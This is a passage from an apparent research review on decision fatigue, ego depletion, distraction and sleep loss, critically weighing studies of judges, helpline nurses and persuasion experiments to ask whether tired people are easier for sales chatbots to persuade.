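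Glöckner found a candidate by simulating a judge who never tires. The judge takes cases in random order and goes on a break rather than start a case that would overrun. Because favourable rulings take longer, fewer of them fit into the time left. With five minutes to go, 12% of the favourable cases would fit and 46% of the unfavourable ones. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, the share among those that fit is only

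(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The long case that did not fit into one session then opens the next, which raises the rate of favourable rulings just after the break. The simulated decline was about as steep as the real one. But the simulated judge can guess how long the next case will take, while Danziger and colleagues report that the real judges knew nothing about the next case. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the decline appeared only if he also dropped the last 5% of cases, as Danziger and colleagues had done, and let neighbouring rulings resemble each other slightly.

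Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, accepted that the order of cases was random and tested the explanation itself. If granting parole tires a judge more than refusing it, a judge who has just granted several requests should be more likely to refuse the next. The data strongly contradicted this prediction in an analysis that treated all judges alike, but separate estimates for each judge clearly contradicted it for only some of them. General tiredness that doesn't depend on a judge's earlier decisions could still explain the decline.

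Meier and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, have since collected 804 new rulings from the same parole setting. Approvals fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on (a d of roughly 0.7 by Glöckner's conversion). Neither the presence of a lawyer nor 11 other recorded characteristics explained the decline. They also found little sign that judges were managing their time as Glöckner had supposed. So prisoners heard late in a session probably did have worse chances, though the effect is much smaller than the first study reported. Hunger or a bad mood could explain it as easily as tiredness.

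### Prescriptions, hand-washing and helplines

In 2014 Jeffrey Linder and colleagues reported that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. A prescription satisfies the patient and ends the visit without the explaining that a refusal takes. Linder wrote in an opinion article, quoted in the limbic's *Decision fatigue erodes doctors’ judgement as the day progresses*, that tired doctors "defaulted to the easy thing". But a later study, *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, found no consistent trend in antibiotic prescribing over the day. Even where there is a trend, fatigue may not be the cause. Doctors who are running late have as much reason to write a quick prescription as tired ones do, and patients seen late in the day may have different illnesses.

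There is much more data on hand-washing. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, tracked 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals over 13.7 million occasions when they should have cleaned their hands. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on the American patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, gives the rates as about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last, a d of roughly 0.2. The decline was steeper when work was more intense, and compliance recovered more after longer breaks between shifts. This pattern fits fatigue well, but failing to follow a rule doesn't show that tired caregivers would be easier to talk into something.

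The third study, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. The cautious decision for a nurse was to arrange for the caller to see another health professional the same day. The odds of this decision rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, and by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next, which is again a d of about 0.2. The number of calls or hours since the start of the shift made no significant difference, so if the nurses were tired, a short rest was apparently enough to restore them.

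### The Swedish registered report

The most careful test so far used data from a similar helpline in Sweden. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) was a registered report, which means the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the new data. They had already used 203,100 earlier calls to work out which comparisons would be fair. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 specialist nurses, who rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately".

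Their predictions came from rational inattention, an economic theory in which gathering information has a cost and people gather only as much as is worthwhile. The theory gives the probability that a nurse will choose rating i:

P(i) = pᵢ e^(uᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ e^(uⱼ/λ)

Here pᵢ is how often she gives that rating overall, uᵢ is how good a choice it would be for this caller, and λ is the effort each unit of information takes, which fatigue is supposed to raise. For example, an invented nurse tells 70% of callers with some complaint to wait and 30% to come in at once. For one caller, coming in is the better choice by 2 units. If her overall habits stay the same, she tells this caller to come in 76% of the time when λ = 1, but only 54% when λ = 2. As thinking takes more effort, her answer depends less on the caller and more on her habits.

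Andersson and colleagues therefore predicted that tired nurses would more often give their personal default, the rating each nurse most often gave for that kind of complaint. They also predicted higher urgency ratings, because a nurse who can't rule out something serious can avoid asking more questions by sending the caller in.

The main comparison used calls between 13:00 and 17:00, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. By then the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 36 minutes and taken about four. Both groups answered calls from the same queue in an essentially random order, and the same staff rotated between the shifts. The second comparison was between calls just before and just after a break, within busy stretches of at least five calls on each side.

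| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Personal default | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| End of shift against start | Urgency | d = 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.10 | 22 |
| Before a break against after | Personal default | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before a break against after | Urgency | d = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 |

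An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. All four Bayes factors in favor of no effect are above 22. Before breaks, both estimates were in the opposite direction to the predicted effect.

These Bayes factors look more decisive than they are, because Andersson and colleagues allowed for very large effects. Their bell curve of possible effects had a standard deviation of 10, although the urgency scale runs only from 0 to 4. A test that allows for such a wide range can hardly distinguish a small effect from none. If we instead expect effects of around d = 0.2, the size the study was designed to detect, the factor of 22 for urgency at the end of a shift becomes roughly 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way.

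The intervals are a better guide, because they barely depend on the effect size the researchers expected. All four exclude effects larger than about d = 0.10, which is good evidence against an effect as large as the one reported from the Scottish helpline. That limit is also far below the 0.31 to 0.35 that Dang and colleagues found in the laboratory after 30 to 40 minutes of work. The intervals do not exclude an effect as small as the 0.07 found in the experiments with brief tasks. They are also based on fewer calls than the headline figure, about 9,600 for urgency in the shift comparison and 3,800 around breaks.

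### Why not compare morning with afternoon?

Andersson and colleagues also analyzed their data by time of day, as many earlier studies had. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. Both the callers and the nurses change over the day, so these figures alone don't establish decision fatigue, though a researcher could have published them as such in good faith. When local clinics are closed, for instance, someone with a minor complaint may wait until morning to call, while someone with chest pain will not. The share of calls rated most urgent would then rise even if the nurses' judgment stayed the same.

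The overlap between shifts removes this problem, because tired and fresh nurses take the same kinds of calls at the same hour. It also separates the effect of hours worked from the effect of time of day, which comparing morning with afternoon can't do.

The study does not separate hours of work from hours awake. A nurse who starts at 14:00 may have got up at 07:00, so she may have been awake nearly as long as a colleague who is about to go home. The result is therefore weak evidence about sleepiness, and the overlap comparison leaves out the night shift. Nobody asked the nurses how tired they felt. Their judgements may have stayed steady because they had a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks, and because software guided them through the caller's symptoms. The two predicted effects could also offset each other. If a nurse usually tells people to wait, falling back on habit lowers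 her urgency ratings and playing safe raises them, so a mixture of the two could leave both averages almost unchanged.

### What the wider literature adds

Maier and colleagues searched eight databases and included 82 studies of healthcare professionals, 72 of them quantitative. Of the tests of decision fatigue in those studies, 45% found a significant effect. Chance alone doesn't explain that many, since only about 5% of tests should be significant if there is no effect and nobody reports selectively. But this kind of count would treat the Swedish time-of-day pattern as evidence of decision fatigue, though that pattern probably had nothing to do with fatigue. It also doesn't show whether the effects are large enough to matter.

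Maier and colleagues found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately. Many inferred it from the time of day, the order of appointments or the time since a break, without measuring tiredness. *Clinical decision fatigue* (2025), another review, counted only 25 empirical studies, which suggests that the count depends heavily on which studies reviewers choose to include.

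According to Andersson and colleagues, few studies in this field were preregistered or checked their results on new data. This matters more than usual because the theory rarely makes clear in advance which option is the easy one. The results they list as consistent with decision fatigue include doctors prescribing more opioids later in the working day and fewer painkillers on night shifts than on day shifts. If an increase and a decrease can both count as support, researchers need to predict one of them beforehand. The Swedish report specified its predictions in advance and found neither effect. It should therefore carry more weight than any of the earlier positive studies, although data from one helpline can't settle the question for every kind of decision.

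### From nurses at work to people at home

Fatigue that makes no visible difference to nurses' ratings could still affect what people buy at home. A nurse who stops thinking carefully may harm a patient and have to answer for it, while nobody checks whether a customer at home has read the terms of a subscription. Tired nurses can also fall back on training, guidelines and their own habits, which were formed over many calls and are often correct. A tired customer may instead accept a default that a company chose because it earned the most money.

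Leisure may also be less tiring than work. Andersson and colleagues cite the view that people hardly tire of enjoyable tasks when they can choose how much effort to put in. So three hours of chatting for fun may be less tiring than three hours of calls with patients, although someone who opens the app after a long shift is already tired.

Customers, unlike nurses, can also leave the decision until tomorrow, and for many offers that is the easiest thing to do. A tired person is less likely to cancel a free trial before it turns into a paid subscription, but also less likely to fetch a credit card and fill in a form. Decision fatigue would thus help a company that charges people unless they object, and hurt one that needs them to act. The woman who bought a paid plan at 1 a.m. had to act to get it, so unless the plan was already selected for her, decision fatigue predicts that she would have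 ignored the offer.

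## Resisting persuasion when distracted or depleted

A persuasive message could overcome a tired person's inertia, particularly if tiredness or distraction also makes it harder for her to argue back. Psychologists have mostly tested this by putting people under cognitive load while they receive a message, or by trying to deplete their self-control beforehand.

### How people resist a message

To argue with a message, a person has to notice that someone is trying to change her mind, think of objections, and let those objections affect her decision. Psychologists call thinking of objections "counterarguing". In *Resistance to Persuasion*, Albarracín and Karan (2022) regard it as the main way people reduce their agreement with a message.

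Any of these steps can fail. A user who takes a chatbot's product recommendation for neutral advice has no reason to look for objections. Someone half-watching a film may recognise a sales pitch but miss the flaw in it. A person can also know that a subscription is overpriced and still buy it, because refusing again feels like too much trouble. Experiments that count people's objections measure only the middle step.

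Other defences take less thought. Albarracín and Karan also describe people avoiding messages they expect to disagree with, recalling the opinion they already hold, and dismissing the source. Someone who believes that companies build chatbots to sell things can turn down an offer without considering its merits, probably even when very tired. However, Albarracín and Mitchell found in 2004 that people who trusted their ability to defend their views on abortion and euthanasia were less likely to choose articles they agreed with, and more likely to change their minds.

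### Why distraction helps weak arguments and hurts strong ones

Distraction doesn't make every message more persuasive, because people need effort to appreciate a good argument as well as to reject a message. The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, takes both into account. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments. People who are willing and able to do this judge a message largely by the quality of its arguments (the central route). People who lack the motivation or the ability rely more on simple cues, such as the speaker's expertise, a pleasant voice or the number of arguments (the peripheral route).

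The model is verbal, but a toy formula shows what follows from it:

persuasion = t × q + (1 − t) × c

A message's persuasiveness can be modelled as tq + (1 − t)c, where t is how much of the judgement rests on thinking about the arguments, from 0 to 1, q is the quality of the arguments, and c is the pull of the cues. If the arguments mostly provoke objections, q is negative. Suppose a friendly, expert-sounding speaker gives c a value of 1, and q is −1 for a weak argument and 3 for a strong one. If t is 0.8 for an attentive listener and 0.3 for a distracted one, distraction raises the weak message's score from −0.6 to 0.4 and lowers the strong one's from 2.6 to 1.6. Thinking less makes a message more persuasive only if its cues are better than its arguments.

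Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had already found this pattern in *Distraction can enhance or reduce yielding to propaganda*. Students listened to a message about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen, and the researchers varied how often it flashed. As the flashes became more frequent, students agreed more with a weak version of the message, which was easy to argue against, and less with a strong version, which was hard to argue against. The distraction interrupted their objections to the weak version and their favourable thoughts about the strong one.

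In this research, a "strong" argument is usually one that produced mostly favourable thoughts when researchers tried it out on other people. A false argument that sounds convincing to an alert reader therefore counts as strong, and distraction should reduce its effect, so the model doesn't predict that distraction helps liars in general. Distraction should help people whose arguments an alert reader would quickly reject, provided that they have something else in their favour, such as charm or apparent authority.

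The formula also leaves out whether people take in the message. Someone too distracted to follow a message won't be persuaded by its arguments, and may miss the cues as well. Distraction therefore has no fixed effect on persuasion, and we can't predict its effect for other messages or at other levels from an experiment that tests only one message at one level.

### Believing false statements under load

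The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. If so, people who are interrupted or under mental load should end up believing false statements they would otherwise have rejected.

In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had people read crime reports in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false. The false statements made the crime look worse for some readers and milder for others. Half the readers also had to watch for a particular digit among numbers on the screen. These readers recommended about 11 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and about 6 when they made it look milder. Among readers without the extra task, the difference was only about a year.

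Later experiments complicated this account. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, found that distraction did not make people more inclined to believe a statement if learning that it was false told them something useful. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, found that statements labelled false influenced people's judgements even when nothing distracted them. Distraction may therefore matter less than Gilbert thought, although people's tendency to use information they know to be false is still worrying.

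Participants in Gilbert's experiments were also told which statements were false. Chatbot users usually have to work that out for themselves and then remember it.

### Time pressure and false headlines

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, tested how well people tell true news headlines from false ones under time pressure. They showed 760 American participants 16 true and 16 false headlines in the format of a Facebook post, and paid five pence for each correct judgement. Half the participants could take as long as they liked, and the other half had six seconds per headline. The time pressure was fairly mild, since the median answer in a pilot study without a limit took 6.9 seconds.

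Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%, which is about one extra mistake in 32 headlines. That fall could have two causes. People in a hurry might become worse at telling true headlines from false ones, or they might become more inclined to call everything true. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by using two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of true headlines that people call true, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false headlines that they call true. If z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, then

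ability to discriminate = z(H) − z(F)

inclination to say "true" = ½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Their inclination to say "true" barely changed, from −0.39 to −0.34 (95% interval for the change: −0.02 to 0.13). Both values are negative because participants in both groups leaned towards calling headlines false.

The first two rows of the table show the answers these estimates imply for an average participant judging unfamiliar headlines. The third row shows an invented group that can tell true headlines from false ones as well as the unhurried group can, but is more willing to believe headlines overall.

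| | Hits per 100 true headlines | False alarms per 100 false headlines | "True" answers per 200 headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 63 | 13 | 76 |
| Six-second limit | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Invented: same ability, more willing to believe | 70 | 18 | 88 |

Hurried people believed more false headlines, with false alarms rising from 13 to 18, but they also rejected more true ones. Hurry therefore made them less accurate rather than more gullible, which a study using only false headlines would have missed. For example, someone in a hurry is slightly more likely to believe a false claim that a product cures insomnia, and slightly less likely to believe a correct warning that it doesn't.

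Some influences on belief were much larger than that of the time limit. Participants were far more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, a shift of 1.50 on the same scale. Time pressure slightly weakened this effect. However, familiarity was not randomly assigned, and people may also think they recognise a headline because it sounds true. Participants were also more likely to believe headlines that suited their own political party, about equally with and without the time limit.

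An earlier experiment fits Gilbert's prediction better. As Sultan and colleagues describe it, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge headlines within seven seconds while also doing a second task, then let them reconsider without either restriction. Reconsidering made people more accurate, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines. This suggests load might increase belief in falsehoods specifically. But people gave their first answers under both load and a deadline, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

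### Arguing back after a depleting task

In depletion studies, the demanding task ends before the message arrives. Any effect on persuasion must therefore come from something that outlasts the task, such as fatigue or a loss of interest in making an effort.

Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, reasoned that counterarguing requires the same kind of control as other acts of self-control. They gave participants a task that was either depleting or not, then a message supporting a policy the participants opposed. Depleted participants resisted the message less, mainly when its arguments were specious. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, since an alert reader would have spotted the flaws.

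The blog post *Is offering candy to dieters a great way to sell them a car?* (2011) quotes the abstract of a similar project by Burkley (2008). In the first of Burkley's four studies, people who had resisted a persuasive message did worse on a later test of self-control. In the next two, depletion made people easier to persuade. In the fourth, this effect appeared particularly when the arguments were strong, which Burkley attributed to the greater effort needed to resist strong arguments.

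Wheeler and colleagues and Burkley agree that depletion weakens resistance, but they disagree about whether it does so when arguments are weak or when they are strong. Both explanations are reasonable, because a depleted person may miss the flaws in a bad argument or may lack the energy to fight a good one. The right explanation might even depend on the topic, since people determined to defend an opinion will work harder against a strong argument than people who only want the right answer. But as with the studies of painkiller prescribing, researchers need to predict one of the two patterns beforehand. Attempts to find the pattern with weak and strong arguments have not always succeeded.

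### Favours, compliments and warnings

Other depletion studies measured compliance. In *The path of least resistance*, Janssen, Fennis and colleagues proposed that many sales techniques work in two steps: answering the first questions uses up the customer's self-control, and the customer then falls back on simple rules, such as returning favours, when the real request comes.

Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009), in *Acts of Benevolence*, tested this idea in six experiments on charitable and volunteering requests. In the first, some students answered 20 multiple-choice questions about their eating habits before being asked to keep a food diary for two weeks. Of these, 74% agreed, compared with 40% of those who received only the request. Those who had answered the questions also produced fewer arguments when asked to argue against their own view on tuition fees (d = 0.68). But only 39 students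 took part, and people who have just described their diet may agree to keep a food diary because they want to seem consistent or have become interested in the subject.

A later experiment depleted students with a task separate from the request. In it, 108 students did either the easy or the demanding version of the crossing-out task. The experimenter then excused half of them from a dull mathematics test as a favour. Among those who received the favour, depleted students volunteered 96 minutes on average and the others volunteered 42. Without the favour, both groups volunteered about 43 minutes.

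On this evidence, depletion makes people respond more to a cue that favours agreeing, rather than making them agree to any request. However, the difference after the favour has a d of 1.16, which is hard to believe for a few minutes of crossing out letters. In the multi-laboratory test that Vohs later led, a similar task had an effect of only 0.12 on persistence. Depletion might affect returning a favour more than it affects persistence, but there is no obvious reason for a tenfold difference.

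Another experiment by Fennis and colleagues used a compliment as the cue. On a university campus, 100 students traced figures for four minutes, either normally or, in the depleted group, with their non-dominant hand while watching it in a mirror. The experimenter praised half of the students for their work, then asked all of them whether they would take part in future studies. After a compliment, 88.5% of the depleted students and 65.4% of the others agreed. Without one, 70.8% of the depleted students and 87.5% of the others agreed.

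The percentages correspond to 23 of 26 depleted students and 17 of 26 others agreeing after the compliment. If one more depleted student had refused, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The compliment also seems to have reduced agreement among students who weren't depleted, from 87.5% to 65.4%, perhaps because they recognised it as flattery. The result is poor support for the theory because it depends as much on praise putting people off as on praise winning them over. Across both halves of the experiment, about 80% of depleted students and about 76% of the others agreed.

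If depleted people follow cues, then cues that favour refusal should make them harder to persuade. *Mindless resistance to persuasion* (Janssen and Fennis, 2017) reports four experiments in which this happened. The cues included a disclaimer on an advertisement, a requester who had broken the norm of returning favours, and signs that other people disliked the offer. With such cues present, people with low self-control complied less or reacted more negatively than people with high self-control. The toy formula gives the same prediction when c is negative. If a chatbot has a bad reputation, tired users could therefore be harder to sell to than rested ones.

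A warning also seems to help. In three experiments reported in *Forewarned is forearmed*, Janssen, Fennis and Pruyn (2010) told some depleted people that someone would try to influence them. Those people complied less and thought of more counterarguments than depleted people who weren't warned, and they resisted as well as people who weren't depleted. Janssen and colleagues attribute this to people conserving their self-control.

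A simpler explanation is that the warning helped them notice the attempt and gave them a reason to make an effort. Albarracín and Karan describe warnings as a general way to increase counterarguing, partly because they irritate people. They also report a meta-analysis of 54 studies on inoculation, in which people first practise against a weak version of an argument. The practice protected them against later messages whether the delay was a day or a week. If that carries over to chatbots, people could prepare in the afternoon for what a sales chatbot is likely to tell them at night. This should help most people whether or not ego depletion exists.

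### Attitudes that moved when behaviour did not

Most persuasion experiments measure only what people think of a proposal. Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood, in *When attitudes and habits don’t correspond* (2018), also measured what people did afterwards. In three studies, the depletion group spent up to six minutes copying a paragraph in English, their second language, with their non-dominant hand. They were not allowed to use the space bar, type the letter e or correct mistakes. The control group copied a paragraph in Hebrew, their first language, without these restrictions.

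In the first study, 98 students who ate meat watched a four-minute video in favour of a vegan diet. Afterwards, depleted students rated veganism 6.36 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated it 5.51 (d = 0.45). In what seemed to be a separate study, everyone then chose the restaurant where they would get a free meal if they won a prize draw. Among the depleted students, 48% chose a vegan restaurant, compared with 52% of the others.

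Depletion seems to have affected attitudes but not behaviour, though the study is too small to rule out an effect on behaviour. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference in choices runs from about 24 percentage points fewer vegan meals among depleted students to 16 points more, and a 16-point increase in sales would be valuable to a company. Everyone had watched the video, so the depleted students might have given higher ratings than the others even if nobody had seen it.

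The second study dealt with that problem by showing half of its 104 participants a video about kindness and the other half a video of beautiful scenery. Participants had received 15 shekels (about four dollars) for taking part and could donate some of it to student research.

| Video | State | Attitude to helping others (1 to 9) | Average donation, in shekels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Depleted | 8.14 | 2.86 |
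| Kindness | Not depleted | 7.31 | 4.83 |
| Scenery | Depleted | 6.88 | 2.90 |
| Scenery | Not depleted | 7.45 | 2.35 |

Depleted people who watched the kindness video expressed the warmest attitudes but gave no more than depleted people who watched the scenery. Itzchakov and colleagues suggest that depleted people fell back on their usual habit of keeping what they had earned. People who weren't depleted gave twice as much after the kindness video as after the scenery video, although their attitudes were slightly less warm. The habit explanation doesn't account for why they gave more without viewing generosity more favorably. With about 26 people in each group, noise could account for much of this pattern.

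Only the third study measured habit. After copying their paragraph, 137 students read an article by a dietitian about the harms of sugar, then chose one of ten drinks in a supposed taste test. Depleted students were more negative about sugar (d = 0.49), but 67% of them chose a sugared drink, compared with 58% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Depleted students also rated their chosen drink as more habitual (d = 0.40). Among the 85 students who chose a sugared drink, those with a stronger habit drank more of it, but only in the depleted group.

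New attitudes might also fail to change behaviour because, according to the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes that people form with little thought tend to be weak. In the first study, Itzchakov and colleagues checked whether depleted people held less extreme attitudes and found no significant difference. This is a narrow test, because people can hold extreme attitudes they are unsure of, and the researchers accept that weak attitudes may be part of the explanation. The evidence for habit is also limited, because students rated how habitual their drink was after choosing and tasting it, and may have overstated the habit to make sense of their choice.

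Across the three studies, the link between attitudes and behaviour was weaker in depleted people (d = −0.51, interval −0.72 to −0.29). Itzchakov and colleagues conclude that a depleted customer who has been talked into liking an unfamiliar product would probably not buy it. They contrast this with the earlier compliance experiments, in which a live person made the request, making it more awkward to refuse. In their own donation study, the request appeared on a computer screen.

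### What the small studies can support

The doubts about brief tasks and small samples also apply to these depletion studies, although none of the multi-laboratory tests measured attitudes or compliance. The three attitude results from Itzchakov and colleagues show how serious those doubts are. Their copying task resembles the restricted writing tasks that, according to Dang and colleagues, produced an effect of 0.20 in two preregistered experiments. If depletion changed attitudes by that amount, a study with the first one's sample would find a significant effect in the expected direction about 16% of the time. The chance would be about 21% for the third study and about 10% for the smaller comparison among people who saw the kindness video. All three would find such an effect only about once in 300 attempts. This task may affect attitudes much more than similar tasks affect anything else,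 but it is more likely that luck and selective reporting made the effects look larger than they are.

The research on distraction and time pressure deserves more trust than the research on depletion. Distraction and deadlines are present while people judge the message, so explaining their effects doesn't require assuming that a lasting resource has run down. The time-pressure experiment was also large enough to measure a small change. Its result fits the distraction experiments, because people who think less become somewhat worse at telling good claims from bad ones, which can make them too sceptical as well as too trusting.

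Depletion might still affect persuasion after longer work. Dang and colleagues found a clear effect on button presses after 30 to 40 minutes, whereas the copying task lasted at most six minutes and the mirror task four. A fair test would tire people for at least 30 minutes, vary the quality of the arguments and record what people actually buy or sign. It would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. The largest groups in the studies by Itzchakov and colleagues had about 70.

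None of these experiments used a chatbot as the persuader, and it isn't clear which of them a chatbot most resembles. Like the donation request, a chatbot appears on a screen, and a user can close the window without offending anyone. But it can compliment the user, do small favours and answer a refusal with another argument, like the people who made requests in the compliance studies. A chatbot can also put a payment button below its message, which leaves little time for a new attitude to fade or an old habit to return. The finding that depleted people change their attitudes but not their behaviour may therefore not apply to chatbots.

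## Sleep loss and giving in to others

A night without sleep tires people far more than a few minutes of a laboratory task does. In the 36-laboratory test of ego depletion, the two groups' ratings of their own tiredness differed by a d of only 0.24. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, by Häusser, Leder and colleagues, compared students who had stayed awake all night with students who had slept, and their ratings of mental fatigue differed by a d of 2.32. Most people who are up late are far less tired than the sleep-deprived students were, which makes the results of sleep experiments hard to apply to them.

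### What a night awake does to attention and judgement

Sleep loss most clearly affects attention. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) gave people a ten-minute test in which a counter started at unpredictable moments and they had to respond as fast as they could. In the second of two tests one morning, rested adults took longer than half a second to respond about twice. This happened about 8 times for those who had been awake all night, and about 11 times for those who had spent five hours a night in bed for a week.

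According to *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, people short of sleep prefer less demanding activities, become more anxious and frustrated, and rely more on rules of thumb than on deliberate reasoning. They also have limited insight into how impaired they are, so someone who feels fine after a sleepless night may still be impaired.

Ordinary evening tiredness is different from sleep loss. At 10 p.m., someone who got up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 15 hours, and her body clock is not long past its early-evening peak. If her work has tired her, an hour on the sofa may help, much as a short break seemed to help the nurses on the Scottish helpline, but it won't remove her need for sleep.

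### Signing a false confession

The best-known experiment on sleep and social influence uses a method from research on police interrogation. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, had 88 students do computer tasks and repeatedly warned them that pressing the Escape key could destroy valuable data. The key is in the corner of the keyboard and a researcher was watching, so the students were unlikely to press it by accident. About a week later they returned at 10 p.m. Half slept in laboratory bedrooms and the other half stayed awake all night under supervision.

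In the morning, each student read an account of their visits that falsely said they had pressed Escape during the first visit and compromised the data. The researchers asked them to tick a box confirming that the account was accurate and to type their name. Eight of the 44 rested students signed (18%), compared with 22 of the 44 who had been awake all night (50%).

Frenda and colleagues report that the odds of signing were 4.5 times as high without sleep (22 students signed and 22 did not, compared with 8 and 36 among those who slept). The probability of signing was 2.75 times as high. By Glöckner's conversion, the effect is d = 0.83, with an interval from about 0.29 to 1.36. Sleep loss therefore probably made students more likely to sign, but the effect could be modest or very large.

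Students who refused saw the statement again, with more encouragement to sign. After this second request, 39% of the rested students and 68% of the sleepless ones had signed, an increase of about 20 percentage points in each group. Among those who had refused the first time, 25% of the rested and 36% of the sleepless students now signed, which is not a significant difference. This comparison may understate the effect of sleep loss, because the half of the sleepless group who gave in most easily had already signed. Even so, the experiment gives no clear evidence that sleepless people are especially bad at resisting repeated requests.

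Sleep loss increased signing much more among students who had given more quick, wrong answers to three puzzles at the first session, before anyone had lost sleep. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The estimate is imprecise, with an odds ratio for the interaction of 3.0 and an interval from 1.1 to 8.0, but it suggests that a night awake makes some people much easier to pressure and barely affects others.

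Frenda and colleagues considered whether the sleepless students had simply failed to read the statement. A check that morning found only two students who weren't following the materials, one from each group, and excluding them didn't change the result. Mood didn't explain it either, since those who signed and those who refused reported similar moods.

A simpler motive, wanting to go to bed, may explain much of it. The researchers presented the statement just before the students left, so signing was the quickest way to get home and sleep. Signing also seemed to carry little risk, because nobody had told the students what would happen if they did. Saul Kassin, a psychologist who studies false confessions, says in the Innocence Project's *Study Reveals Lack of Sleep Can Cause False Confessions* that exhausted people are more likely to "do whatever it takes to end a punishing current situation".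 *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* calls depleted self-control a prominent explanation of why suspects confess, but the Escape-key experiment didn't measure self-control after the night awake.

If the students signed in order to leave, the result may not apply to a chatbot that is trying to sell something, because the quickest way for its user to get to bed is to close the app. As with decision fatigue, sleepiness would help the company only where agreeing is easier than leaving.

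### Remembering things that did not happen

The students who signed may have known that the accusation was false. Researchers have tested people's memories to find out whether sleep loss changes what they believe. In *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories of Event Details* (Frenda, Patihis and colleagues, 2014), participants looked at photographs of two incidents, one of which showed a man breaking into a parked car. They then read accounts of the incidents that got six details wrong. Finally, they answered questions about the photographs and said where they remembered each detail from. An answer counted as a false memory only if the participant gave the wrong detail and said it had been in the photographs.

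The researchers recruited 104 students, who either slept or stayed up all night. Some saw the photographs in the evening beforehand, and the others saw them the next morning. Everyone read the misleading accounts in the morning. Among students who saw the photographs in the morning, those who had stayed up had more false memories than those who had slept (d = 0.56). The difference was not significant among students who had seen the photographs the evening before.

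Lack of sleep therefore seemed to matter when people witnessed the event, not when they later read something false about it. A tired witness may form a poor memory, which a later account can easily overwrite. This is different from being gullible when tired. If so, a person who learned the facts while rested would not be at much extra risk if a chatbot misstated them late at night. However, the evidence is weak, because the result only just reached significance and the rested students in the evening group had also been able to sleep after seeing the event, which may have changed their memories.

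Lo and colleagues used the same procedure with 24 wrong details, and their participants went through all three stages after losing sleep. Adults who had been awake all night gave the wrong detail more often than rested adults (d = 0.99). After a week of five-hour nights, the effect was 0.53 in adults, which was not significant with 20 people in each group, and 0.58 in adolescents, which was barely significant. None of the differences was significant on the stricter measure, which also required people to say that the detail came from the photographs. The earlier experiment had found a significant effect only on the stricter measure. The differences were in the same direction on both measures in both experiments, so sleep loss probably has some effect, but the second experiment is at best a partial replication of the first.

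Compliance can look like false memory. In an earlier part of their project, Frenda, Patihis and colleagues asked 193 students whether they had seen nonexistent video of the hijacked plane crashing in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. On a questionnaire, 54% of those who had slept five hours or less the night before said they had seen it, compared with 33% of the others. When an interviewer asked again, still suggesting that the video had been widely shown, only 21% of the short sleepers and 20% of the others said yes. Students with a real false memory should have said yes both times, so the short sleepers had probably ticked "yes" on the questionnaire without much thought. They may also have differed from the others in ways besides sleep, since nobody had assigned them to sleep badly.

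A 1996 study by Mark Blagrove is similarly ambiguous. Sleep-deprived people gave in to leading questions about a story more often than rested people did, but they may only have been agreeing with the questioner. Blagrove also tested the two groups at different times of day.

### Is taking more advice a mistake?

The experiment by Häusser and colleagues is closer to what people do with chatbots. They had 96 students estimate the flight distances between European cities, showed them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. The students knew how good each adviser was. One ranked 7th out of 100 earlier participants and was wrong by 16% on average, and the other ranked 52nd and was wrong by 55%. A student who first guessed 400 km, saw an estimate of 500 km and settled on 450 km would have given the advice a weight of 50%. The average weight was 43% among sleepless students and 34%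 among rested students.

More weight is not necessarily worse. If a student's own errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate final answer gives the advice a weight of

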